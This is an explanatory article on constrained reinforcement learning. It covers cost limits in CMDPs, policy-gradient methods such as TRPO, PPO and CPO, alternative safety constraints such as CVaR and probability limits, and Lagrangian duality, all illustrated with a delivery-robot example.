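# Constrained Reinforcement Learning: Cumulative Cost Limits, First-Order Policy Methods and the Trade-off with Reward

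## Agents, rewards, costs and cost limits

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost (such as collisions, energy use or harm to people) under a limit that its designers set. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. If the arm is free to try anything, it could damage itself or the plant around it, or injure somebody working nearby.

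A designer could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward after every accident, but would have to guess the size of the penalty. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) explain in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that too heavy a penalty keeps the agent from exploring, while too light a penalty can lead to hazardous behaviour. A limit is often easier to state. Sometimes the task determines the limit, as in the example of a robot with a finite store of energy that Liu, Halev and Liu give in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*.

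### The decision problem

The agent is the learner, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step t, the agent observes a state s_t (for example, its position, speed and battery level), picks an action a_t and receives a reward R(s_t, a_t), which is a single number. The environment then moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, together with a distribution μ over starting states, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

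A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent. The reward return of a policy is its expected discounted total,

J_R(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

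where E_π averages over all the courses that events may take under π. An ordinary agent looks for the policy with the largest J_R.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function C(s, a) and a cost limit d. Cost accumulates exactly as reward does,

J_C(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ],

and the problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit is feasible. If a policy exceeds it, the excess is its violation. Achiam and colleagues state the definition for any number of costs, each with its own limit, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. The limit on an expected total is the standard form, though designers sometimes want a different guarantee, such as a bound that holds at every step.

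### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot chooses each day between a fast route and a slow one. The cost might be the number of near-collisions with pedestrians. The fast route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 4, while the slow route has a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 1. The cost limit d is 2. Each day is a complete episode with one state and one decision, so discounting has no effect, and a policy is just the probability p that the robot takes the fast route.

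| Policy | Reward return J_R | Cost return J_C | Against the limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast (p = 1) | 10 | 4 | over by 2 |
| Always slow (p = 0) | 6 | 1 | under by 1 |
| Coin toss (p = 0.5) | 8 | 2.5 | over by 0.5 |

To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to compare actions, and three quantities do that work. The value V_R(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π. The action value Q_R(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

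A_R(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Cost has its own V_C, Q_C and A_C, with C in place of R.

For the coin-tossing robot, V_R is 8, so the fast route has a reward advantage of +2 and the slow route −2. V_C is 2.5, so the fast route has a cost advantage of +1.5 and the slow route −1.5. A positive cost advantage is undesirable because it means the action has a higher cost than average. In realistic tasks these values can't be looked up in a table, so Zhang and colleagues train one neural network to estimate the reward values and another to estimate the cost values.

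### Where the framework comes from

The CMDP is much older than the 1999 book by Eitan Altman to which Kushwaha and colleagues credit it. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the subject to one chapter of a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as warehouses and queues. Kallenberg took up Derman's open problems in a doctoral thesis and published a monograph in 1983. Keith Ross wrote a thesis on CMDPs and queues in 1985 and co-wrote *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* with two others in 2020.

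Early applications were mostly outside robotics. Kallenberg's example is a stockkeeper who wants to minimize total cost while keeping shortages below a given number. Routledge, the publisher of Altman's book, describes a single controller with several objectives, including short delays and high throughput.

These researchers could often assume a modest number of states and known transition probabilities P. Under those conditions linear programming, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints, finds an optimal policy. The trick is to change the unknowns. In place of π, the program solves for x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a. The reward return is then Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) and the cost return is Σ x(s, a) C(s, a), and both are linear in x. One further equation per state keeps x consistent with the dynamics:

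Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_s',a' P(s | s', a') x(s', a').

In words, visits to s equal starts in s plus discounted arrivals. The policy is then π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a' x(s, a'). *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this formula in matrix form. For the delivery robot, the program is to maximise 10·x_fast + 6·x_slow subject to 4·x_fast + x_slow ≤ 2, x_fast + x_slow = 1 and x_fast, x_slow ≥ 0.

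A cost limit also changes the character of the answer. An ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that involves no chance and is best from every starting state. With a cost limit, as Kallenberg notes, there is in general no policy that is best from all starting states at once, so the problem has to fix the starting distribution μ in advance. The best policy may also need to randomise, though only a little. Ross proved in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) that, with K limits on long-run average costs, an agent never needs to randomise in more than K states. (The proof assumes that every non-random policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states.)

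Linear programming is impractical for large problems because it has one unknown for every pair of state and action, and it requires the transition probabilities P. Simulated walking robots are a common test in this field, and one standard model has a state of 18 numbers. Even if each number were rounded to one of ten values, there would be 10^18 states. Achiam and colleagues, like nearly all of the modern field, therefore use policy search, in which a neural network with parameters θ represents the policy π_θ and an algorithm adjusts θ using samples of the agent's experience.

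### Policy gradients and surrogates

The gradient of the return is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the return rises fastest. The most common way to estimate it from samples is

g = E[ ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) · A_R(s, a) ].

The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. The advantage weights that direction, so the update makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. P does not appear in the formula, so the agent needs only to act and record what happened.

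The robot's policy has a single parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so θ = 0 is the coin toss. At θ = 0, the gradient of J_R is 1. The same formula with A_C in place of A_R gives the gradient of J_C, which is 0.75. Both gradients are positive, so raising θ to increase reward also increases cost.

Each gradient estimate is valid only for the policy that collected the data, and collecting data is slow. To get more out of one batch, algorithms reweight old samples by the probability ratio

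r(θ) = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

An action that the new policy picks twice as often as the old one gets double weight. The average of r(θ)·A_R over the old samples is called a surrogate, and it estimates how much reward the new policy would gain. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 for the fast route and 0.8 for the slow one, so the surrogate gain is 0.5 × 1.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.4. With cost advantages in place of reward advantages, the surrogate for the increase in cost is 0.3. Both estimates are exact here, since J_R rises from 8 to 8.4 and J_C from 2.5 to 2.8. An algorithm can therefore predict a violation of the cost limit before it runs the new policy.

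The surrogate is exact here only because the robot has a single state. In longer tasks, a new policy also takes the agent to states that the old policy seldom visited, so the old data contain little information about them. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that the surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope at the old policy. A small enough step that improves one will therefore improve the other, but the slope alone doesn't determine how small the step must be.

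### How far one update may go

Their method, TRPO, caps the distance between the old policy and the new one. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. In state s,

KL(π_old, π_θ) = Σ_a π_old(a | s) · log( π_old(a | s) / π_θ(a | s) ).

For the robot, the step from p = 0.5 to 0.6 has a KL divergence of 0.02, and a leap to 0.9 has one of 0.51. TRPO maximises the surrogate while the average KL divergence over visited states stays at or below a number δ. The policies within that distance form the trust region. In its simulated walking experiments TRPO used δ = 0.01, which would let the coin-tossing robot go no further than about p = 0.57 in one update. (The order of the two policies in the formula matters, and some later algorithms swap them, but for steps this small the difference is slight.)

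Enforcing such a cap is where second derivatives come in. The KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, at the old policy, so its slope there is zero and a gradient carries no information about it. The leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ (θ − θ_old)ᵀ F (θ − θ_old),

where F, the Fisher information matrix, has one row and one column for every parameter of the network. The best step within the cap points along F⁻¹g, the gradient after multiplication by the inverse of F. The robot has one parameter, so its F is a single number, 0.25. The network that TRPO trained on Atari video games had 33,500 parameters, which was small even then, and its F has over 1.1 billion entries. Methods that work with F are second-order. A first-order method uses gradients alone.

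*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that implementations use the conjugate gradient method, which approximates F⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying F with a vector instead of inverting this enormous matrix. For TRPO, Schulman and colleagues say that this step and the line search after it take only slightly more computation than the gradient itself. Papers on first-order methods often say that competing methods must invert the matrix, which is true mathematically but a little unfair to how those methods are implemented.

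The better objection to second-order constrained methods, made by Zhang and colleagues, is that they add the errors from a quadratic approximation and an inexact matrix inverse to ordinary sampling error. In practice, the resulting policy often breaks the cost limit, and the algorithm needs further steps to recover.

### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the cap with something much simpler. Their method, PPO, maximises

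L(θ) = E[ min( r(θ)·A, clip(r(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ],

where A is the estimated advantage and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the ends of the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. A typical ε is 0.2. Gradients suffice to optimise this, and the algorithm can make several passes over the same batch of data.

Suppose the coin-tossing robot chose the fast route one day, with A = +2. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.2 and the objective for that sample rises from 2 to 2.4. At p = 0.7 the ratio is 1.4 and the unclipped term is 2.8, but the clipped term is still 2.4, and the objective is the smaller of the two. The objective is therefore flat above p = 0.6, so the gradient is zero and the sample no longer raises p. If earlier steps on noisy data had instead lowered p to 0.3, the ratio would be 0.6, the unclipped term 1.2 and the clipped term 1.6. The objective would then equal the unclipped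 term, which still has a slope, so the sample could raise p again. Clipping removes a sample's gradient once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that improves the objective, but keeps the gradient if the policy has moved the other way.

Policy updates clearly need some restraint of this kind. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with no restraint averaged −0.39, which was negative because of a collapse on one task. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82, and the best version that penalised KL divergence instead scored 0.74. With so few runs, the gap between those two is weaker evidence than the gap between clipping and no restraint.

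PPO has since spread well beyond robotics. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate a trust region without the overhead of second-order methods. The approximation is loose, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that clipping limits the incentive to move the policy but puts no hard bound on the ratio or the KL divergence. Because all samples share the same parameters, an update driven by one sample can push another sample's ratio well outside the clipping interval.

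Clipping does not enforce a cost limit, because PPO's objective does not include the cost function C. Small steps only delay the robot's arrival at the always-fast policy. Each PPO update measures its ratios from the latest policy, so the clipping interval moves as the policy changes. If each update raises the fast route's probability p until clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, p climbs from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.72, then 0.86. The cost return climbs from 2.5 to 2.8, then 3.2, then 3.6, against a limit of 2.

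## What a limit on expected cumulative cost promises

If the delivery robot takes the fast route one day in three, its cost return is 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, exactly its limit. Its reward return is then about 7.33, the highest of any feasible policy. But on a fast day its expected cost is 4, twice the limit. More generally, when a single cost limit makes the best policy randomise, it does so between two actions, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, and the lower-cost action offsets the higher-cost one.

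The condition J_C(π) ≤ d limits the average cumulative cost over starting states, the policy's random choices and noise in the environment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee a cost of at most d in every episode. The limit also does not cover the policies the agent runs during learning, unless the designer imposes it on each of them.

For a harder case, compare two policies for the robot. The steady policy incurs a cost of 2 every day. The erratic policy incurs a cost of 200 on one random day in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Both have a cost return of 2, so both are feasible. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that an algorithm that reacts only to the difference J_C − d treats such policies alike.

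Testing may not reveal the difference either. If an engineer runs the erratic policy for 100 days, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that no bad day occurs and the measured cost is 0.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the starting distribution μ changes, for example when the operator moves the robot to a busier depot. Even with μ fixed, a policy can offset high cost from some starting states with low cost from others. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) found this in *Sauté RL* when they trained policies on a simulated double pendulum. They used CPO, the method of Achiam and colleagues, which builds the cost limit into TRPO's update, and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. Both methods learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and the average cost was within the limit.

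### Other ways to limit cost

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint. Several of them, and another from finance, would distinguish the steady policy from the erratic one.

**A limit at every step** requires C(s_t, a_t) ≤ c for all t. A speed limit is one example, and c can change along the way, as speed limits do. Discounting makes no difference because, as *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) notes, multiplying such a condition by a positive number leaves it unchanged. A per-step limit doesn't cap the total, since a driver can obey every speed limit and still burn any amount of fuel. Conversely, a policy can keep its expected total within budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for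 Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two by deriving a threshold for each step from the remaining budget and time.

**A limit on the probability of leaving a safe set** requires

P(s_t ∈ S_safe for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

This suits collisions, where even one is too many. It also covers future states, which a check on the present state does not. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, distinguish states that are safe now from states that stay safe under the policy. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour five metres from a wall has not yet hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

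**A limit on the worst tail** uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. With X for the total cost of an episode, the condition is

CVaR_α(X) = min_u { u + (1/α) · E[max(X − u, 0)] } ≤ d.

(In some papers, α is the fraction left out, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here.) Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its CVaR for the worst tenth is 100.

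**An almost-sure budget** requires P(X ≤ d) = 1, so episodes over the limit have probability zero. A battery imposes this kind of budget, because using less energy yesterday doesn't help a robot whose battery is flat today.

The comparison of the two policies below treats each day as one decision. For the probability limit, a day is "safe" if it incurs no cost.

| Limit | Condition | Steady: 2 every day | Erratic: 0, or 200 on one day in 100 |
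|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | mean ≤ 2 | met (2) | met (2) |
| Every step | each decision costs at most 2 | met | broken |
| Probability | safe on at least 99% of days | broken (0%) | met (99%) |
| Worst tail | CVaR for the worst tenth ≤ 2 | met (2) | broken (20) |
| Almost-sure budget | total ≤ 2 with probability 1 | met | broken |

The erratic policy satisfies the probability limit and the steady one violates it, because the limit restricts how often bad days occur, regardless of how bad they are. A designer who chooses this limit because it seems stricter should check that the safe set captures what matters. The choice of α also matters, since the erratic policy's CVaR is 200, not 20, when calculated over the worst hundredth of days.

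Some of these limits imply others. The mean never exceeds the CVaR, and the CVaR never exceeds the maximum, so an almost-sure budget guarantees the tail limit and the tail limit guarantees the expected one. An expected limit can also guarantee a probability limit if the designer sets the cost C to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit of δ on the undiscounted total keeps the agent safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, and it can be very conservative. If a robot that enters an unsafe state remains unsafe for 20 steps, a limit of 0.05 allows this in only one episode in 400, although the designer would have accepted one in 20.

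Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 on mean cost per episode. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, so their results are weak evidence of how high costs can run when a policy meets it. The one clear exception was CPO on a task called PointGoal1, where the mean cost was 19 and the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. CPO's return on that task was only 2.9, while three of the other algorithms earned about 25.

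### Discounted in training, undiscounted in the results

J_C discounts later costs, but benchmarks usually report the undiscounted total for an episode. In Tetteh and Fleming's tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted total, while the algorithms train their value functions on discounted cost.

Suppose a policy costs 0.025 at each step. Over 1,000 steps its total cost is 25, which equals the limit, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is only 2.5. An algorithm that compared the discounted total with 25 would allow ten times the intended cost. A simple fix is to rescale the limit. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) divides a per-step limit by 1 − γ, which here gives 0.025 / 0.01 = 2.5.

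Rescaling works only if the cost is spread evenly. If a policy incurs a cost of 1 on each of 25 steps and nothing otherwise, the benchmark reports 25 wherever those steps fall, but the discounted total is 22.2 if they come at the start of the episode and about 0.001 if they come at the end.

Many implementations therefore mix discounted and undiscounted costs. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, the limit applies to undiscounted episode costs, and discounting appears only in the network that estimates future cost. This compares the right quantity with the limit, but the cost advantages still give little weight to distant consequences. At γ = 0.99, a collision 300 steps after the action that led to it counts for about 5 per cent of its undiscounted cost. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning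 for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) offers a more thorough solution by dropping discounting altogether. It replaces the discounted surrogate with one for average cost per step, and derives a bound on the worst violation that an update can cause.

Discounting also weakens the bridge from expected cost to probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, spread the allowance δ evenly over the steps of an episode and discount both the unsafe steps and the allowance. For an episode with steps 0 to T, they prove that the agent then stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ·κ(γ), where

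κ(γ) = (1/(T + 1)) · Σ_k γ^(−k), with k running from 0 to T.

Without discounting, κ is 1. Their humanoid robot's episodes last 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 decisions a second). At that length, κ is about 1.3 for γ = 0.999, which reduces a nominal 99 per cent guarantee to 98.7 per cent, and about 30 for γ = 0.99, which reduces it to 70 per cent. These are worst cases, in which every unsafe moment comes at the end of the episode, and the robots did better than the bounds. A designer can restore the full guarantee by dividing the allowance by κ, but the agent must then be more cautious.

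### A budget that the agent can see

An ordinary CMDP policy chooses its action from the current state alone, and that state needn't include how much cost the agent has already run up. The agent can't become more careful as its budget runs out if it has no record of the budget. Sootla and colleagues' method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), adds that record to the state:

z_0 = 1, z_(t+1) = (z_t − C(s_t, a_t)/d) / γ_C,

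where γ_C is the discount factor for cost. They set γ_C to 1 in their experiments, so z is simply the fraction of the budget that is left. Suppose the delivery robot can adjust its driving during the day. With a limit of 2, its first near-collision takes z from 1 to 0.5, the second takes it to 0 and a third takes it to −0.5. Once z is negative, the environment replaces the normal reward with a fixed penalty. All of this happens in a layer of code around the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on top of it unchanged.

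Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy that avoids the penalty stays within the budget with probability one. Real training needs a finite penalty. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high cost, but some reappeared at penalties of 10,000 or more, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

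Their results for Car Goal, in which a simulated car must reach a target beside a hazardous area, show that the mean and the tail of the cost distribution can differ widely. The 90 and 99 per cent quantiles are the costs that 90 and 99 per cent of episodes did not exceed.

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
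| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian with CVaR | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| TRPO with Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté gave up very little of the task score and removed nearly all of the cost. The comparison is a little hard on CPO and the Lagrangian method, however. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so a limit on the mean asked for almost nothing, and both methods met it. They solved the problem that they were given. Sauté's record isn't spotless either. A mean of 0.22 with a 99 per cent quantile of 0 implies that at most one episode in a hundred had any cost, and that those episodes averaged at least 22, which is over the budget. (The figures come from data gathered in training, so the final policy may have done better.)

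A more basic problem with almost-sure budgets is that sometimes no policy can meet them. If near-collisions on the robot's slow route follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, about 8 per cent of days on that route have three or more, so even the most cautious policy sometimes breaks a hard budget of 2. Sootla and colleagues fixed the hazards in place in their navigation tasks partly to avoid such unsolvable problems. Tetteh and Fleming tried a budget in the state on PointGoal1, with a new layout for every episode. None of their four settings brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit, though they trained each setting only once.

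### Limits on probability

For a long time, researchers had a practical reason to avoid probability limits: policy-gradient methods need a gradient, and nobody had an exact formula for this one that they could estimate from samples. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived it. For an agent that starts in a safe state,

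∇_θ P(safe throughout) = E[ G · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ],

where G is 1 if every state in the episode was safe and 0 if any was not. Each fully safe episode makes all of its actions more likely, and an unsafe episode contributes nothing.

A year later the same researchers asked how much reward a designer loses by using a cumulative limit as a stand-in. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they compare two problems. One requires the agent to stay safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ; call its best return R_prob. The other limits the expected share of unsafe steps to δ/(T + 1), which is strict enough to guarantee the same probability; call its best return R_cum. Their theorem is that

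R_cum ≤ R_prob ≤ R_cum + λ·δ·T/(T + 1).

The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the strict cumulative limit also meets the probability limit. The right-hand one holds because a policy that is safe throughout in a fraction 1 − δ of episodes is in unsafe states for at most a share δ of its steps on average, so it meets a looser cumulative limit of δ. Moving from the strict limit to the loose one can raise the best return by at most λ times the change in the limit, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier at the strict limit. With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the strict limit allows unsafe states on 0.05 per cent of steps and the loose one on 5 per cent.

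The theorem sets an upper bound on the advantage of a probability limit but doesn't show that the advantage exists, since R_prob and R_cum may be equal. It also assumes that the network can represent every policy. The evidence for an advantage therefore has to come from experiments, which mostly support it. In a navigation task, agents under the probability limit generally earned more reward at the same measured level of safety. In a simulated lunar landing with a cap on speed and a target of 95 per cent safe episodes, the cumulative limit reached 89.0 per cent and the better of two probability methods reached 95.3 per cent. On a benchmark called CarGoal1, the probability method was safe in 99.06 per cent of episodes with a return of 14.62, against 89.38 per cent and 7.85 for the cumulative method. The spread around the 89.38 per cent figure was about 30 percentage points, so the size of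 the gap in safety is uncertain.

The formula can leave the agent with little to learn from on harder machines, because G is almost always 0 if almost every early episode contains an unsafe moment. Mestres and colleagues report that the probability constraint tended to stall training, possibly for this reason. They used a cumulative cost for their humanoid and drone.

### Why expected limits remain the standard

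The cost return is linear in the visit counts x(s, a), which makes linear programming possible. The probability of leaving the safe set during an episode is not linear in these counts. In two-step episodes, for example, one policy might be unsafe on both steps in half of its episodes and on neither in the rest, while another is unsafe on exactly one step in every episode. Both average one unsafe step per episode, but the first leaves the safe set in half of its episodes and the second in all of them. The average number of visits is therefore not enough to calculate this probability.

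Wachi and colleagues give the practical benefit of linearity as one reason expected limits are popular. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal R − λC is V_R − λV_C, so an algorithm built for ordinary rewards can handle the combination without modification. If the policy class is rich enough, the best return under an expected limit also equals the best bound that any choice of λ can give. For probability limits, Chen and colleagues can prove only that the two differ by at most λ·δ·T/(T + 1).

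For some costs, the average is what matters. Suppose the robot's cost is tyre wear or money spent on electricity. Over 10,000 days the steady policy costs 20,000, and the erratic one has an expected total of 20,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A fleet operator who pays the bills once a year has little reason to care which policy produced them. If the cost is injuries to pedestrians, the difference matters a great deal, and the operator should limit the tail or the probability as well.

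## Lagrange multipliers as the price of cost

The delivery robot's owner could subtract a price λ from the reward for each near-collision instead of limiting the number of near-collisions. The fast route is then worth 10 − 4λ and the slow route 6 − λ. If λ is 1, the fast route is worth 6 and the slow route 5, so the robot always takes the fast route. If λ is 2, the fast route is worth 2 and the slow route 4, so it always takes the slow route.

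This price is a Lagrange multiplier. It joins the reward and the limit in a single function, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the two expected sums merge into one:

L(π, λ) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t (R(s_t, a_t) − λC(s_t, a_t)) ] + λd.

The last term is the same for every policy, so the agent can ignore it and train on the reward r − λc.

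### Finding the right price

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at the price λ. This is the dual function. For the robot, with d = 2,

g(λ) = max(10 − 4λ, 6 − λ) + 2λ = max(10 − 2λ, 6 + λ).

| Price λ | Fast route after the price | Slow route after the price | g(λ) | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | always fast |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | always fast |
| 4/3 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 7.33 | indifferent |
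| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | always slow |

For any price λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on the return of every feasible policy. The Lagrangian subtracts λ·J_C from a policy's return and adds λd, which never lowers the total for a feasible policy because its J_C is at most d. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds. For the robot, the lowest bound is 7.33, at λ* = 4/3. The best feasible policy, which takes the fast route with probability 1/3, has the same return, so the duality gap, the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return, is zero.

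The dual problem also has a much simpler form. It has one unknown per cost limit, regardless of the size of the policy network, and g is always convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in λ.

### Why the gap is zero

A zero duality gap is usual when the objective is concave, but J_R is not concave in the policy. Suppose a robot reaches a second junction only if it takes the fast road at the first, and earns 1 only if it takes the fast road at both. Always choosing fast earns 1 and always choosing slow earns 0. If we average the two policies' action probabilities, the robot takes the fast road with probability 1/2 at each junction and earns 1/4 on average. A concave function would give at least 1/2.

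Averaging the visit counts x(s, a) from the linear program gives a better result. Half of the visits to the first junction end in "fast" and half in "slow", but every visit to the second junction comes from the all-fast policy and ends in "fast". The policy with these counts tosses a coin at the first junction and always chooses fast at the second, and it earns 1/2. Theorists usually multiply the counts by 1 − γ, so that they sum to 1, and call the result an occupancy measure.

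This works in general. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that a policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce the visit counts of any policy, even one that depends on the whole past. The linear program's formula turns the counts into such a policy. The original counts satisfy the balance equation for this new policy, and with γ below 1 that equation has only one solution, so the two policies have the same counts. The average of two policies' counts is therefore always the count of some policy, whose reward and cost returns are the averages of the two policies' returns.

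Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) used this fact in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost return strictly below the limit. In the proof, P(d) is the best return under the limit d. Averaging the visit counts of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that meets the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two returns, so P at the midpoint is at least that high. P is therefore concave, and the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a standard result of convex analysis, then implies that the gap is zero.

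The requirement of a strictly feasible policy is called Slater's condition. The robot meets it because the slow route costs 1 against a limit of 2. The condition also keeps the price finite. At λ*, the slow route's Lagrangian is 6 + λ*(2 − 1), which can't exceed 7.33, so λ* is at most 4/3. The general bound, for any strictly feasible policy π, is

λ* ≤ (P(d) − J_R(π)) / (d − J_C(π)).

If even the safest policy is only slightly below the cost limit, the multiplier λ may have to be very large. With a limit of 0.5, which neither route can meet, g(λ) = max(10 − 3.5λ, 6 − 0.5λ) falls without bound as λ rises, so there is no optimal multiplier λ*. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves a zero duality gap and an explicit bound on λ* for agents that see only part of the state.

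### Neural policies

The theorem allows every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues assume that, for any policy, some setting of the network comes within ε of it, where ε bounds the summed difference in action probabilities in any state. The network's dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B_R + λ·B_C) · ε / (1 − γ),

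where B_R and B_C are the largest reward and cost per step and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With B_R and B_C equal to 1, λ = 4/3, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 2.33, in a problem where the highest conceivable return is 100. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) extends this kind of result to risk-averse constraints, though in practice its method needs a heuristic search over an auxiliary variable.

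Paternain and colleagues tested their theory on a small grid with two bridges. The shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. When they found the best path exactly for each multiplier value, the duality gap effectively vanished. It shrank more slowly when they took only one policy-gradient step per value. Policies that treated groups of neighbouring squares alike had larger gaps, and the coarsest of them failed to learn the task.

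The assumption about ε is stronger than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that networks for continuous actions usually output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A single bell curve can't represent a policy that sometimes passes an obstacle far to the left and sometimes close on the right, but a cost limit often requires such a mixture.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

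The zero gap also depends on the environment having one fixed set of transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't trust the simulator may want a policy that performs well and stays within its limits under the worst dynamics in some range. The gap can then be positive, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

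Their example has two states, which we can call home and away. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at home, where it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. From away, the agent always returns home. It must accumulate a minimum discounted time away, with γ = 0.5, which is a cost limit with the sign reversed. The worst case for reward is that most attempts succeed, while the worst case for time away is that most fail.

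Ma and colleagues print a minimum of 1, which no policy can reach because the worst-case time away is never more than 2/9. Their stated gap of 21/22 is therefore not a valid example. Their formulas do give a valid example if the minimum is 0.1. The best policy then earns 1.727 and the dual value is 1.755, a gap of about 0.027.

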